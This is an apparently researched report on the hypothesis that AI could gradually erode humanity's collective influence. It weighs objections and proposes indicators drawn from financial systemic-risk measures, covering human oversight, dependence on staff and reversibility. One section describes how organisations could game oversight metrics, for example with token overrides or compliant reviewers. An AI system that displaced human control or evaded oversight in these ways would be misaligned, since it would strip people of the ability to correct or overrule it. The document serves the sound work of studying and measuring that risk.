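Substitutes can also be weaker than they seem. People who have always relied on elections may have no unions or local groups through which to organise a strike. Cecchetti and colleagues list lack of substitutes among five sources of systemic risk in finance. Assessors rating a system that weakens one channel could at least ask what people would use instead, and whether anyone is automating that too.

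## Would voters, owners or well-aligned AI systems stop the process?

Voters could probably interrupt a gradual loss of influence if they acted while institutions still needed them. Owning capital or having a loyal AI assistant seems to offer weaker protection, because both work best for people who already have something to bargain with. More broadly, critics object that the hypothesis leaves out how societies fight back, and that people might have good reasons to hand decisions to AI.

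### Voting against it

The process that Kulveit and colleagues describe would probably take years, and along the way people would lose jobs and have disputes with automated offices. Some people would very likely notice what was happening, and in a democracy they could elect someone who promises to stop it.

The US midterm elections of November 2026 offer some evidence. Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Hashim, 2026) reported that voters also passed more than 30 ballot measures restricting data centres, and that campaign groups favouring AI safety rules did far better than the industry's groups. One industry group, Leading the Future, had started with more than $100 million. According to *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026), it reported no new donations in the last quarter before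 the vote. It then lost the only competitive race it had entered.

AI wasn't the main reason people voted as they did, though. *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) cites one poll in which fewer than 0.5% of voters named AI or data centres as their most important issue, and another in which 3% called AI the country's most important problem. The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech*, however, attributes the Democrats' victories partly to anxiety about AI and technology. Both could be right, since AI can add to worries about jobs, corruption and electricity bills without being many people's top issue.

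The 3% is surprisingly low given how worried people are. A September poll cited in Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), *Trump's AI stance is politically toxic*, found that 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. If a danger that dramatic is barely a priority, a slow loss of collective influence might be even less of one.

*Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) builds a theory on this kind of short-sightedness. In this theory, governments attend to visible crises, which use up the money and experts needed for slower problems. They then delegate more to AI, which keeps applying the values that prevailed when its goals were set. In Sahoo's simulation, people's capacity to contest decisions falls past the point of recovery within 15 to 20 years, or 25 to 35 years if governments adopt standard safeguards. These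 figures depend on the model's assumptions, not on data from real governments, so they illustrate the argument more than they support it.

The election partly fits Sahoo's account, because voters acted most directly on something they could see. But a limit on data centres restrains total computing power regardless of its use, so it works a little like Borio's top-down limits for banks. Hashim quotes a Goldman Sachs warning that temporary bans could affect about 45% of planned US expansion. Such a limit is crude, because it restricts medical research along with automated tax audits, and companies can build in other countries.

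New federal laws may be less suited to the problem. Hashim expects Congress to pass mandatory testing and approval of the most powerful models, which would again mean judging models one at a time. The president would have to sign such a law, and Irwin, Hashim and Ford expect the winning party to divide over AI (*Will Democrats splinter on AI?*, 2026). Congress can investigate without the president's agreement. The law firm WilmerHale predicts more oversight and enforcement in the coming year in its advice to clients, *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026).

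So the objection holds up reasonably well for now, but it is less secure over the long run. Under the hypothesis, votes lose their force after the state stops needing people, and the American state still needs them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. Both sides would therefore expect a healthy political response in 2026. A law that slowed automation at real cost to companies and then survived several rounds of lobbying would support the objection. The hypothesis would gain support if large majorities kept asking for limits and didn't get them, especially in countries that depend least on their citizens' work.

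### Owning the machines

In *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, the AI researcher Beren Millidge rejects the argument that, if AI does all the work, people could live comfortably on rents and dividends and keep control by owning the AI. Millidge compares these owners to England's landed aristocracy, which entered the Industrial Revolution with much of the country's wealth and a firm hold on Parliament. Over the next century or so, the aristocrats lost their dominance to people who had started with much less.

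Landowners can lose most of their share of a country's wealth without anyone seizing their estates. Suppose they hold 80 of the country's 100 units of wealth. Land grows in value by 1% a year, and industry, which other people own, grows by 4%. After a century the landowners have 216 units out of about 1,226. They are nearly three times as rich as before, but their share has fallen from 80% to 18%.

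Landowners could have avoided this by selling fields and buying railway shares, and some did. Modern savers can do it more easily because an index fund buys into new industries automatically, but only once companies have listed their shares. Anthropic first sold shares to the public in November 2026, at a valuation of $1.3 trillion, according to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). By then, ordinary savers had missed most of the growth, except through listed companies that had invested in Anthropic.

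The comparison is also limited because the aristocrats lost power to other people. Their decline shows that a ruling class can own a lot and still lose power, but not that humans as a whole could lose it to machines. Many aristocrats also remained comfortable as they declined, so they are a better precedent for relative disempowerment than for absolute disempowerment.

Millidge is still probably right to distrust mere ownership, because owning something isn't the same as controlling it. Shareholders who can't follow what AI managers are doing will find it hard to give them useful instructions. Ownership also depends on courts and police to enforce it, and may be worth little if those institutions stop responding to people.

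Most people own too little to live on anyway, so they would need redistribution, which Kulveit and colleagues worry would make them dependent on the state. Alaska, which pays residents a yearly dividend from a fund built on oil revenue, gives some idea of what that could look like. In 2016 the governor vetoed about half of the payment, and the following year the state's supreme court ruled that residents had no automatic right to it. But the dividend became a major issue in the next election for governor, so people who depended on it still had some power.

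Giving people assets would probably protect them better than a yearly payment, because seizing assets is a more drastic step for a government than cutting a payment. The objection would be stronger if ownership of AI companies spread widely and small shareholders sometimes changed what the companies did. It would be weaker if wages fell while ownership stayed concentrated, or if governments could cut people's payments without losing votes.

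### A loyal adviser for everyone

If developers solve the technical problem of alignment, so that every AI system faithfully serves its user, the systems could warn people that they are losing influence and help them respond. Duvenaud replies that a loyal assistant might still correctly advise a firm to replace its staff. This reply depends on a collective-action problem, in which each person's best choice leaves everyone worse off.

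Imagine ten employers in a small town. Each gains 3 by automating but costs each of the other nine 0.5, because laid-off workers spend less in the town. Whatever the others do, an employer is better off by 3 if she automates, and a loyal adviser will tell her so. If all ten take this advice, each gains 3 but loses 4.5, ending up 1.5 worse off than if nobody had automated.

Better advisers might help the employers avoid this outcome. Ten AI systems could draft a contract overnight in which each employer promises to keep her staff if all ten sign. Refusing would then void the agreement and leave the refuser 1.5 worse off, so each employer should sign. Without that condition, each would prefer to stay out while the others signed. AI could make such contracts much cheaper to negotiate and monitor, which supports the objection.

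Such an agreement is harder to maintain among ten thousand employers, because a single holdout or a newcomer from the next town can undermine it. It may also be illegal, since EU competition law prohibits agreements between companies that restrict competition, including by limiting technical development. If so, the employers would need a government to impose the rule, and the outcome would again depend on whether governments listen.

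The laid-off workers have a worse problem, because they aren't parties to the contract. Their AI advisers may be as capable as the employers', but they have little to offer in return for keeping the jobs. Even good negotiators are limited by their clients' bargaining position, which people would lose under the hypothesis.

Millions of people might still vote differently if AI systems they trusted warned them that their own influence was shrinking. That would also give the companies that train these systems a worrying amount of influence over elections.

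It's unclear whether collective-action problems get easier or harder when everyone has a brilliant AI adviser. An adviser that can find a workable agreement can also find a loophole in it, or a threat that forces the other side to give way. Researchers could study this by having large groups play games, with and without AI delegates, in which everyone gains if enough people contribute. It would support the objection if delegates kept cooperation going while newcomers joined, and a real agreement of this kind that lasted for years would be much stronger evidence. It would count against the objection if delegates mostly escalated disputes or helped their users free-ride.

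### The missing opposition

In *Why do we need social singularity?* (August 2026), Petr Jedlička of the Czech Academy of Sciences finds that Kasirzadeh's paper and Kulveit and colleagues' paper include only feedback that makes things worse. Neither allows for the opposite kind, in which a change provokes people to resist it.

This omission can matter a lot. Modest resistance makes the most difference where automation would otherwise spread furthest. In the earlier example of companies copying one another, every ten that automated pushed five more to follow, so an initial ten became nearly 20. Suppose every ten also provoke enough strikes and new rules to stop two others. The total then falls to about 14. If every ten push nine more to follow, the same opposition reduces the total from 100 to 33.

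Jedlička discusses five groups of mechanisms that could redirect the process. They wouldn't all slow it down.

| Mechanism | Example | Likely effect on a gradual loss of influence |
|---|---|---|
| People act on their interpretation of events | A false rumour can cause a run that ruins a bank | Could go either way |
| Groups organise for and against a technology | English textile workers broke machines in 1811–12 | Slows it, if the opponents win |
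| Early choices become hard to reverse | An 1846 law settled the width of Britain's railway tracks | Makes it more lasting |
| Countries adopt technology differently | The EU has stricter AI laws than the US | Makes it uneven |
| People bond with AI or rebel against it | Children in one study became attached to robots within days | Could go either way |

He expects these mechanisms to lead to several possible futures instead of one smooth decline. In one, "AI-loyalists", whose livelihoods depend on the industry, come into conflict with people who have lost work or autonomy to it. He uses the term "social singularity" for the point at which reactions to expected AI become strong enough to redirect its development, perhaps before the AI exists. The votes against data centres might be a small early example.

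Defenders of the hypothesis can reply that opposition often fails. The British government sent thousands of soldiers against the machine-breakers and made their crime punishable by death. Those soldiers could at least have refused their orders, which automated forces might not do. Kulveit and colleagues consider revolt only briefly and expect AI-enhanced security forces to contain it. Jedlička thinks they give conflict too little attention, though he accepts that a failed uprising could strengthen the existing order for decades.

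Differences between countries are a bigger problem for the strong thesis, which requires the loss to be global as well as permanent. One large region that kept people important to its institutions would be a counterexample, and perhaps a model for others. Military and economic competition might eventually force it to change course, but a rich bloc could resist for a long time.

The critique makes a smooth slide into powerlessness look unlikely, but it does less to show that societies would avoid ending up there. Jedlička allows that events could follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before unrest interrupted them. His account is also hard to test, because it permits so many outcomes and doesn't specify when each mechanism becomes decisive. One could compare industries or countries where opposition to AI was strong with those where it was weak. If AI had taken over much less work and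 authority where opposition was strong, and the gap was still there after ten years, that would support him. If the gap soon closed, competition would look like the stronger force.

### Handing over by choice

Some transfers of decisions to AI are good. If self-driving cars kill fewer people than human drivers do, insisting on human drivers leads to more deaths. Someone who reasons this way about one decision after another might conclude that people should gladly give up a great deal of control.

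This idea caused a public quarrel in November 2026. *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026), an Axios article, cited unnamed people familiar with internal discussions who said that some Anthropic employees think humanity will hand authority to superintelligent AI, and in many cases should. It also cited past remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, in favour of turning "life-critical" decisions over to AI, along with his view that people should stay in charge in many other cases, even where they decide worse. The article included Anthropic's statement that it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight. Meta's Alexandr Wang and OpenAI's Sam Altman had both recently defended human control without naming Anthropic.

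Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. As Castro (2026) recounts in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, he wants AI to remain subject to democratic processes, and he accused Axios of blurring the line between AI governing society and AI completing a task. His examples of tasks included driving a car and designing a cancer drug. He added that society might need to slow or stop some uses, such as those threatening severe job disruption. Axios stood by its report, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* (2026) noted that his post didn't address his earlier remarks. Amodei also complained that rival executives repeat slogans about human control without changing their products (Mills, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*).

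Five days later, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. None of these executives publicly defended rule by AI, so their stated positions are closer than the quarrel suggests.

Amodei's distinction works well for a single decision but less well for cumulative automation, because each system in the invented city only completes tasks. Nobody decided that AI should govern, yet the four systems together changed what the mayor could do to her opponents.

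It's also doubtful how much of this would be a choice. Dean Ball, an OpenAI executive, describes a "silent consensus" in the industry that AI will displace people as the driving force of society. He told a Harvard audience that people share this view because they think the outcome is inevitable, not because they think it is good (The Harvard Crimson, *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects "Silent Consensus" That AI Will Sideline Humans*, 2026). Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, quotes an AI developer who expects benevolent rule by AI but says it isn't his "preferred outcome". Two anecdotes can't establish what the industry thinks, but both describe people who seem more resigned to the outcome than in favor of it.

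John Stuart Mill argued that freedom doesn't include the right to sell oneself into slavery, because the sale would end the freedom that justified it. A permanent handover of control to AI, even if freely chosen, would raise the same problem and would also bind later generations who had no say. A reversible handover would be much easier to defend.

The best evidence for this objection would therefore come from organisations that gave decisions to AI and took them back when the public objected, without losing more than they could bear. The objection would also be stronger if people still approved of many handovers after seeing their combined effect. It would look much weaker if people approved of each handover but rejected the combined effect, or if they tried to take a decision back and found that nobody still knew how to make it.

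## Which indicators would show a system-wide loss of influence?

A useful set of indicators would cover how much institutions still depend on people, whether people's decisions still change outcomes, how many organisations rely on the same AI models, and how hard it would be to give a function back to people. Researchers have proposed many measures of single trends, such as the share of income that goes to workers, but most would not show how losses in different parts of society combine. Financial economists have worked longer on a similar problem, so their measures are a good place to start.

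### How finance measures risk to the whole system

The best-known indicator of risk that builds up over time is the credit-to-GDP gap:

gap = (credit to households and companies ÷ GDP) − long-term trend of that ratio

If credit is 180% of GDP and the trend is 160%, the gap is 20 percentage points, which means lending has grown unusually fast by the country's past standards. The trend uses only data from earlier years, so a supervisor can calculate the gap before a crisis.

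Drehmann, Borio and Tsatsaronis (2011), in *Anchoring countercyclical capital buffers*, compared how possible indicators behaved around more than 40 banking crises in 36 countries. The gap between the credit-to-GDP ratio and its long-run trend gave the best warning, often rising three or four years ahead with few false alarms. It was poor at signalling that a crisis had begun, partly because borrowers draw on existing credit lines when trouble starts. Every indicator gave some false signals, so supervisors can't avoid using judgement.

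Two other measures estimate how much each institution adds to the danger at a given moment. ΔCoVaR ("delta CoVaR"), which the economists Tobias Adrian and Markus Brunnermeier devised, starts from value at risk, the loss that a bank or a system should exceed only rarely, say 1% of the time:

ΔCoVaR = the system's value at risk when a bank is in distress − the system's value at risk when that bank is in its normal state

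If these two figures are $160 billion and $100 billion, the bank's ΔCoVaR is $60 billion. ΔCoVaR measures association, so the bank might be dragging others down, or they might all be suffering from the same property slump.

Brownlees and Engle (2017), in *SRISK*, estimate how much capital a firm would lack after a severe fall in the stock market:

SRISK = kD − (1 − k) × W × (1 − LRMES)

Here D is the firm's debt, W is the market value of its shares, and k is the capital it needs as a fraction of its assets, which they set at 8%. LRMES is the fraction of its market value that the firm would probably lose in the slump. They define a slump as a fall of more than 10% in a month. Money and Banking's *Brexit and Systemic Risk* describes a version that uses a 40% fall over six months.

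Suppose two banks each have debts of 90 and shares worth 10. Each needs capital equal to 8% of that total, or 8, so both have 2 to spare. In a slump, the first bank's shares would lose half their value and the second's would lose a fifth. The first would then have 5 but need 7.6, and this shortfall of 2.6 is its SRISK. The second would have 8 and need about 7.8, so it would still have enough capital. A supervisor who looked only at today's accounts would give both banks the same rating.

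Brownlees and Engle calculate SRISK for the whole system by adding up firms' capital shortfalls and ignoring surpluses, because spare capital at strong firms is unlikely to reach failing ones during a crisis. Their measure ranked Lehman Brothers and Bear Stearns among the top contributors to US systemic risk as early as the start of 2005. Economists at the Federal Reserve (2020) pointed out that it may still be too low. For example, if a bank is equally likely to end a slump with a shortfall of 4 or a surplus of 4, its SRISK is zero because the two outcomes average out, even though a rescue would cost 4 half of the time.

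SRISK is systemic because it is calculated as if the whole market had already fallen, and ΔCoVaR is systemic because it links one bank's distress to losses across the financial system. The credit-to-GDP gap is calculated without assuming any distress, but it can reveal a build-up of credit across all lenders that no single bank's accounts would show.

Many national statistics do neither. White (2004), in *Making macroprudential concerns operational*, welcomed the new indicators that international bodies were collecting, but called them "micro data grossed up to macroprudential dimensions". They didn't show how risk was distributed or how one firm's reaction would affect the others. The credit-to-GDP gap is also an aggregate, but it is useful because researchers checked it against actual crises.

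In Columbia Business School's *Unraveling Systemic Risk* (2011), Ciamac Moallemi argues that a regulator shouldn't let one firm's gains cancel another's losses. He suggests using his framework for phone networks and electricity grids too. For human influence, the rule about gains and losses would mean not treating a shareholder's extra influence as compensation for what a laid-off clerk has lost.

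It would also mean measuring each loss as if other losses had already happened. In the earlier example of five ways to stop a harmful policy, weakening the fifth reduced people's influence about ten times as much as weakening the first by the same amount. An ordinary indicator would record the two losses as equal.

### The metrics that Kulveit and colleagues propose

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025, first version) suggests investigating metrics for the economy, culture and politics, and for the interactions between them. The table covers the main metrics.

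| Metric | Data that exist | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Labour's share of GDP | National accounts | It also includes top executives' pay |
| AI's share of GDP | Sales of AI companies | Misses most of what AI does inside other companies |
| Major company decisions made mainly by AI | Very little | A person may formally approve what AI has decided |
| Spending by unsupervised AI | Some payment records | Small purchases may swamp the few that matter |
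| Human share of popular content | Labels and AI detectors | Detectors make mistakes, and people may write what AI suggests |
| Relationships between people and AI | Surveys and chat logs | AI may replace loneliness, not friends |
| Complexity of laws | Texts of laws | Laws were complex before AI, which can also explain them |
| AI in courts, policymaking and security | Some purchasing records | The most important uses may be secret |
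| Whether democratic mechanisms affect outcomes | Polls compared with policy | Governments may shape the opinions they follow |
| AI in lobbying | Lobbying disclosures | Spending may rise because opposition is strong |

The best data are economic, since governments have collected them for decades. Kulveit and colleagues note that labour's share of US GDP stayed near 60% for over a century, so a lasting fall would be striking. But it wouldn't show the cause, because higher rents or less competition between companies can also lower labour's share.

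One proposed indicator is AI's share of the economy, counted separately from labour and capital, but this is hard to measure. Suppose an accounting firm replaces staff who cost $1 million a year with an AI service that costs $50,000. The AI company's sales rise by $50,000, and the other $950,000 becomes profit for the firm or savings for its clients. A statistic based on AI sales would record a twentieth of the change.

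Data on culture are patchier. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking who makes popular content, how ideas spread, and how well AI can persuade people or invent ideologies. They also want companies to monitor how deployed systems influence their users, which is roughly what Sharma and colleagues did with Claude. Counting human-made articles would not measure the influence of whoever chooses which articles people see.

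The most direct measure of people's political influence is whether public opinion affects what governments do. In 2014 Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page compared survey answers on 1,779 proposed US policy changes with what the government later did. Once they allowed for the views of wealthy people and interest groups, average citizens seemed to have almost no independent influence. Critics replied that wealthy and average citizens usually want the same things, which makes their influence hard to separate. If researchers can't agree on how much influence people had before modern AI, they'll struggle to show that AI has reduced it. They could still look for changes by applying the same method every year.

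The interaction metrics matter most for this hypothesis but have the least data. Kulveit and colleagues suggest looking for early signs of feedback loops and studying AI's role in activities that turn one kind of power into another, such as lobbying. A researcher could check whether politicians become less responsive to voters in regions where wages have fallen because of AI. This would require linking employment data, voting records and opinion polls, which different bodies usually hold. White feared that systemic problems would fall "between the cracks" as each supervisory agency expected another to act, and the same could easily happen here.

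### An index of cultural influence

Sahoo (2026), in *Memetic Capture*, turns some of these ideas into a Cultural Human Influence Index. It is a weighted average of four sub-indices, each running from 0 to 1:

- **Production** is 1 minus AI's share of the attention people give to news, music and other kinds of culture.
- **Selection** is the share of decisions about what people see that have meaningful human oversight, weighted by each channel's audience.
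- **Participation** is the time people spend interacting with other people, divided by the time they spend interacting with people or AI.
- **Diversity** is the variety of AI-made culture divided by the variety of human-made culture, capped at 1.

Suppose a country scores 0.70 on production, 0.19 on selection, 0.95 on participation and 0.75 on diversity. With equal weights, its index is about 0.65, which sounds moderately healthy even though people oversee less than a fifth of what reaches the audience.

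An average can hide a problem in one area. Sturgeon and colleagues found that Anthropic's models supported users' agency best overall but did worst at avoiding the manipulation of users' values. Sahoo partly avoids this problem with a rule that triggers a regulatory review whenever any one sub-index falls by more than a set amount within twelve months, with the burden of proof on the companies that deploy the AI. But a steady decline just below that amount each year would never trigger a review.

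Another weakness of the diversity formula is that its score can rise while culture becomes less varied. The formula divides the Shannon entropy of AI-made culture by that of human-made culture. Entropy is 3 bits for eight equally common styles and 4 bits for sixteen, so if AI-made culture has 3 bits and human-made culture has 4, the score is 0.75. If human artists then start to copy AI and their work also drops to 3 bits, the score rises to a perfect 1. Sahoo recognises that the human baseline could drift in this way and would have citizens' assemblies adjust the minimum score. Continuing to compare AI-made culture with human culture from a fixed year would also help.

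The assemblies, chosen by lottery, would also set the weights and warning levels. This seems fair, since people disagree about which parts of culture matter, but it would make countries' scores hard to compare. If AI had already changed what people want, as Sahoo fears, the assembly members might see nothing wrong.

### Measuring power in bits

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, define power as the ability to achieve many different goals, whatever a person happens to want. They designed the measure as an objective for AI systems to pursue, but it could in principle serve as an indicator. For each possible goal, C is the person's chance of achieving it, with a discount for delay. Her power, in bits, is

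I = log₂(sum of C² over all her possible goals)

Someone who is certain to achieve whichever of eight goals she chooses has log₂ 8 = 3 bits. If she has only a 50% chance with each goal, the squared probabilities sum to 8 × 0.25 = 2, which gives log₂ 2 = 1 bit. The recommended version squares the probabilities because this gives more weight to goals that people can reliably achieve.

They combine people's power in a way that protects the weakest. In a simple version,

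P = −log₂(sum of 2⁻ᴵ over all people)

Two people with 3 bits each have a combined score of 2. If one has 5 bits and the other has 1, the score drops to 0.91, although their bits still add up to 6. Even if the stronger person became all-powerful, the score would rise only to 1. In this measure, as in SRISK, a large surplus in one place doesn't make up for a shortage elsewhere.

Calculating the score for a country would require a model of everything its people might want and how likely they are to get it. Nobody has such a model, and Heitzig and Potham illustrate their theory with small invented situations. They also expect the measure to miss some aspects of power.

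The measure would have two problems even with a perfect model. The combined score falls by one bit whenever the population doubles and everyone keeps the same power, so statisticians would need to correct for population growth. The measure also starts from individuals. Because a single voter almost never decides an election, it could give the right to vote hardly any value, even though millions of voters together can remove a government. Heitzig and Potham suggest that one could measure the power of groups instead, but don't develop this version.

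The third problem is that people could score very highly while depending completely on a helpful AI. If it gave them whatever they asked for, they would achieve most of their goals, at least until it stopped. Heitzig and Potham suggest correcting for this by assuming a small chance that the AI will start to act randomly or against people. How large a chance to assume would be a matter of judgement.

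### Other attempts to track influence

The website *Tracking AI Influence* already collects indicators of AI's role in the economy, culture and other parts of society. *The AI Power Disparity Index* proposes a combined measure of how much power different organisations have to shape AI. The index could reveal growing concentration of power among AI companies, but it wouldn't show whether institutions still needed human workers, such as clerks in a tax office.

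A country index in *AI-Amplified Democratic Backsliding* combines AI capability with ordinary indicators of democracy, on the reasoning that the same AI is more dangerous in an authoritarian state. If an indicator isn't available for a country, the index scores the country without it. This is a sensible way to handle poor data, but it can raise the score of a country that withholds bad results. A country with scores of 80, 70 and 20 on three equally weighted indicators averages 57. If it stops publishing the data for the worst one, its average rises to 75.

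*A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026), a paper from the research organisation RAND, recommends tracking who belongs to "decisive coalitions", the groups whose agreement is enough to settle a matter. For example, a bank's credit committee might have five members who decide by majority. If AI systems take two seats, the three remaining people can still approve or refuse a loan on their own. If AI systems take a third seat, they can decide alone and the people no longer can. Each replacement lowers the human share of seats by 20 percentage points, but only the third transfers control.

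### Four indicators to use together

The four indicators below are an original proposal, based partly on the work above, and nobody has tested them as a set. A government could apply them to each important function, such as collecting taxes, policing, making payments or reporting news.

| Indicator | Question | Possible test |
|---|---|---|
| Dependence on people | How long would the function continue if its staff refused to work? | Records of strikes and absences |
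| Effectiveness of human decisions | When people object to what an AI system recommends, how often does the outcome change? | Follow a random sample of objections to the end |
| Concentration on shared models | If one provider's AI failed or made a mistake, how many functions would it affect? | Supplier records and identical test cases |
| Return to people | How much time and money would people need to run the function again? | Unannounced drills without AI |

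Dependence on people comes closest to what step 2 of Kulveit and colleagues' argument describes. The number of employees is a poor measure of it, because an office may keep a hundred people it doesn't need. A better test is what would stop working if they left. The invented port had fewer human crane drivers every year, but until the fifth crane was automated, a strike could still close it.

The number of AI decisions that people overrule is a poor measure of whether oversight works. If staff overrule 1% of a system's decisions, the system may be excellent, or the staff may approve nearly everything without reading it. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) offers a better standard, which is that human choices must shape the final result. If a doctor disputes an AI diagnosis, for example, the hospital must be able to change the diagnosis and act on the change. Auditors could insert known errors into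 the work and check whether reviewers catch them. However, a commenter on *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* warns that tests of oversight tend to miss institutional incentives. Staff may spot an error, but their managers may ignore it for fear of being sued. Auditors therefore need to track each objection through to the final outcome.

A regulator could start measuring concentration by counting how many functions use the same provider. Models from different companies can also fail on the same cases, as the evidence on correlated errors showed. The regulator could therefore send identical loan applications to every bank and count how often all the banks wrongly refuse the same person.

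The last indicator is reversibility. Moon and Boudreaux recommend that organisations check whether they could restore human decision-making, which requires keeping the expertise and institutional knowledge to do it. The US Naval Academy stopped teaching navigation by the stars in about 2006 and resumed in 2015, when the Navy was worried about attacks on GPS. Resuming was fairly easy because there were still people who could teach the subject, but it might have been much harder after forty years.

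Separate figures are also most likely to mislead when they measure the ability to return to human staff. Suppose ten towns have automated their tax offices, and each would need 100 trained clerks to run its office by hand. The region has 300 retired clerks. Each town can truthfully report that it could return to human staff within weeks, but only three could do so at the same time. A government should therefore ask how long the return would take if every town attempted it at once. The spare clerks are like the surplus capital that Brownlees and Engle leave out.

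Averaging the four indicators would be a mistake. A function that runs without people is less worrying if people could take it back within a week. A function deserves attention if nobody can take it back, it no longer needs its staff, and their objections have no effect, even if it scores well on concentration.

### Telling help from displacement

More use of AI doesn't always mean less human influence. A deaf woman who follows council meetings through AI captions depends heavily on AI, but she has more say in local politics than before. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* argues that delegation alone isn't disempowerment, since people may still be able to overrule, replace or reorganise the systems they use.

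Kulveit and colleagues list how to distinguish beneficial help from harmful displacement as an open research question. One approach is to look at what happens when people object to what an AI system does. A woman who uses AI captions can switch them off, but a welfare claimant who disputes an automated benefits decision may have nobody to appeal to. Another approach is to compare what people can do without the AI now with what they could do before they had it. The captions pass this test because the woman can still do everything she could do before. A town that can no longer collect taxes by hand fails it, even if its residents like the new system.

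Researchers also need to find out where people actually delegate decisions to AI. *The Social Consequences of AI Delegation* (2026) warns against assuming the answer, and adds that human values and norms change with the tools people use. A survey may therefore find that people are content with a decision they once would have resisted, perhaps because they have learned that the AI decides better, or because they have stopped imagining an alternative. A satisfaction survey can't distinguish between these explanations, but offering people a real choice between AI and human decisions might.

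### Setting warning levels without past crises

Drehmann and colleagues could test their indicators on dozens of crises. *On the long-run calibration of the credit-to-GDP gap* (Kauko and Tölö, 2019) used almost 150 years of data from 15 countries and concluded that a much more flexible trend than the usual one worked best for calculating the gap. Even *The credit-to-GDP gap and countercyclical capital buffers* (Drehmann and Tsatsaronis, 2014), which defends the gap, accepts that many criticisms of it have merit. No country has lost its collective influence to AI, so an indicator of gradual disempowerment that never gave a warning would have made no errors so far.

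Some warning levels, such as the port's fifth automated crane and the credit committee's third AI seat, follow from how an institution works, so they can be set without past cases. They are probably the most reliable levels, but each applies to a single institution. It's much less clear how many ports, committees and tax offices a country can automate before its people lose control of it.

Rentier states offer some evidence, but their governments still needed human soldiers and officials, so the comparison could make a given level of automation look safer than it is.

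For a whole country, it seems more sensible for warning levels to trigger an investigation than automatic restrictions. A false alarm would then lead only to a few months of research, so the government could set the levels low. To catch slow declines, it should compare each reading with a fixed starting year as well as with the previous year. It could also lower the levels for one indicator when others are already poor, because each further loss then matters more.

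### Preventing manipulation

Drehmann and colleagues say a good indicator should be hard for individual institutions to manipulate. The credit-to-GDP gap meets this standard well because one bank can rarely change a country's total credit by much. Many indicators of human influence would be easy to manipulate, since they depend on what organisations report about themselves.

Sahoo's selection index counts human oversight as meaningful only if people overrule the AI often enough. A company could meet that condition by telling staff to reject one recommendation in fifty, whether or not anything is wrong with it. A bank that has to keep people on its credit committee could choose people who always agree with the AI.

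Random audits and unannounced drills are harder to fake because the organisation doesn't know what the auditors will test. Outsiders can also collect some of the data without the organisation's help, for example by sending test applications to banks. Using several indicators also helps. For example, a town that keeps idle clerks so that it appears to depend on people might still do badly in a drill, because clerks who never do the work will forget how.

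Governments also have reasons to manipulate the results, particularly if they benefit from needing people less. An independent statistics office could help prevent this, as it does with inflation figures. But a would-be autocrat could learn from detailed results which offices could still obstruct him, and therefore which to automate first. The statistics office might publish national figures and share the details only with parliament and the courts, although this would make the figures harder for outsiders to check.

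## What do the available figures show so far?

US employees are on course to receive a smaller share of national income in 2026 than in any year since 1929, and employers are hiring fewer people for some kinds of office work. AI is probably part of the reason for the weaker hiring, but the fall in employees' share began decades before generative AI. Nearly all the available figures measure work or income, so neither change shows that people have lost influence over institutions.

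Work and income matter here because they give people some of their influence. But a figure measures influence directly only if it records whether people can change what an institution does. Few statistics do this, and most of the figures below cover only the United States.

### Pay as a share of national income

Wages and benefits made up 49.6% of US gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026, according to International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026). Gross domestic income is what people and companies earn from production, including pay, profits and rent. 2026 could be the second year since records began in 1929 in which workers get less than half. The first was 1929 itself, at 49.5%, according to the U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis' official annual series, *Shares of gross domestic income*. The International Business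 Times article says 2026 could be the first.

| Period | Pay as a share of gross domestic income |
|---|---|
| 1929 | 49.5% |
| 1970 (the peak) | 58.4% |
| 2000 | 56.6% |
| 2008 | 55.3% |
| 2012 | 52.3% |
| 2022 | 51.7% |
| 2025 | 50.9% |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 49.6% |

About three-quarters of the share's fall since 1970 happened before OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of 2022. The share has dropped by 2.1 percentage points since 2022, which isn't unusually fast, since it dropped by 3 points in the four years to 2012. Economists have blamed the earlier decline on offshoring, weaker unions and the growth of a few very profitable companies, among other things, and all of these could still be lowering the share.

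A fall in workers' share below 50% has no special significance. The U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis revised its figure for 2024 from 51.9% to 51.4% within a year, a bigger change than the current 0.4-point gap between workers' share and 50%.

Another official measure of the labour share fell to a record low of 52.8% in the second quarter of 2026, according to the U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*. Reuters' *Fed's Barr* (2026) reports that this measure stayed between about 60% and 65% from the Second World War until early this century. The measure covers only businesses and counts part of what self-employed people earn as labour income, so comparing a new figure from one series with an old figure from the other would be misleading.

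Total pay is probably still growing. EconoTimes' *Corporate Earnings Rise to 13.37% of U.S. GDP* reports that corporate earnings grew by 23% in the year to the third quarter, while the economy grew by 6% before adjusting for inflation. If total income grows by 6% and pay's share falls from 50.9% to 49.6%, total pay still rises by about 3%. Pay growing more slowly than total income would fit relative disempowerment, but it could also be a temporary effect of the AI investment boom. When companies buy chips for data centres, the chip makers' profits rise immediately, while the buyers spread the cost over several years, so labour's share can fall even if the chips never replace any workers.

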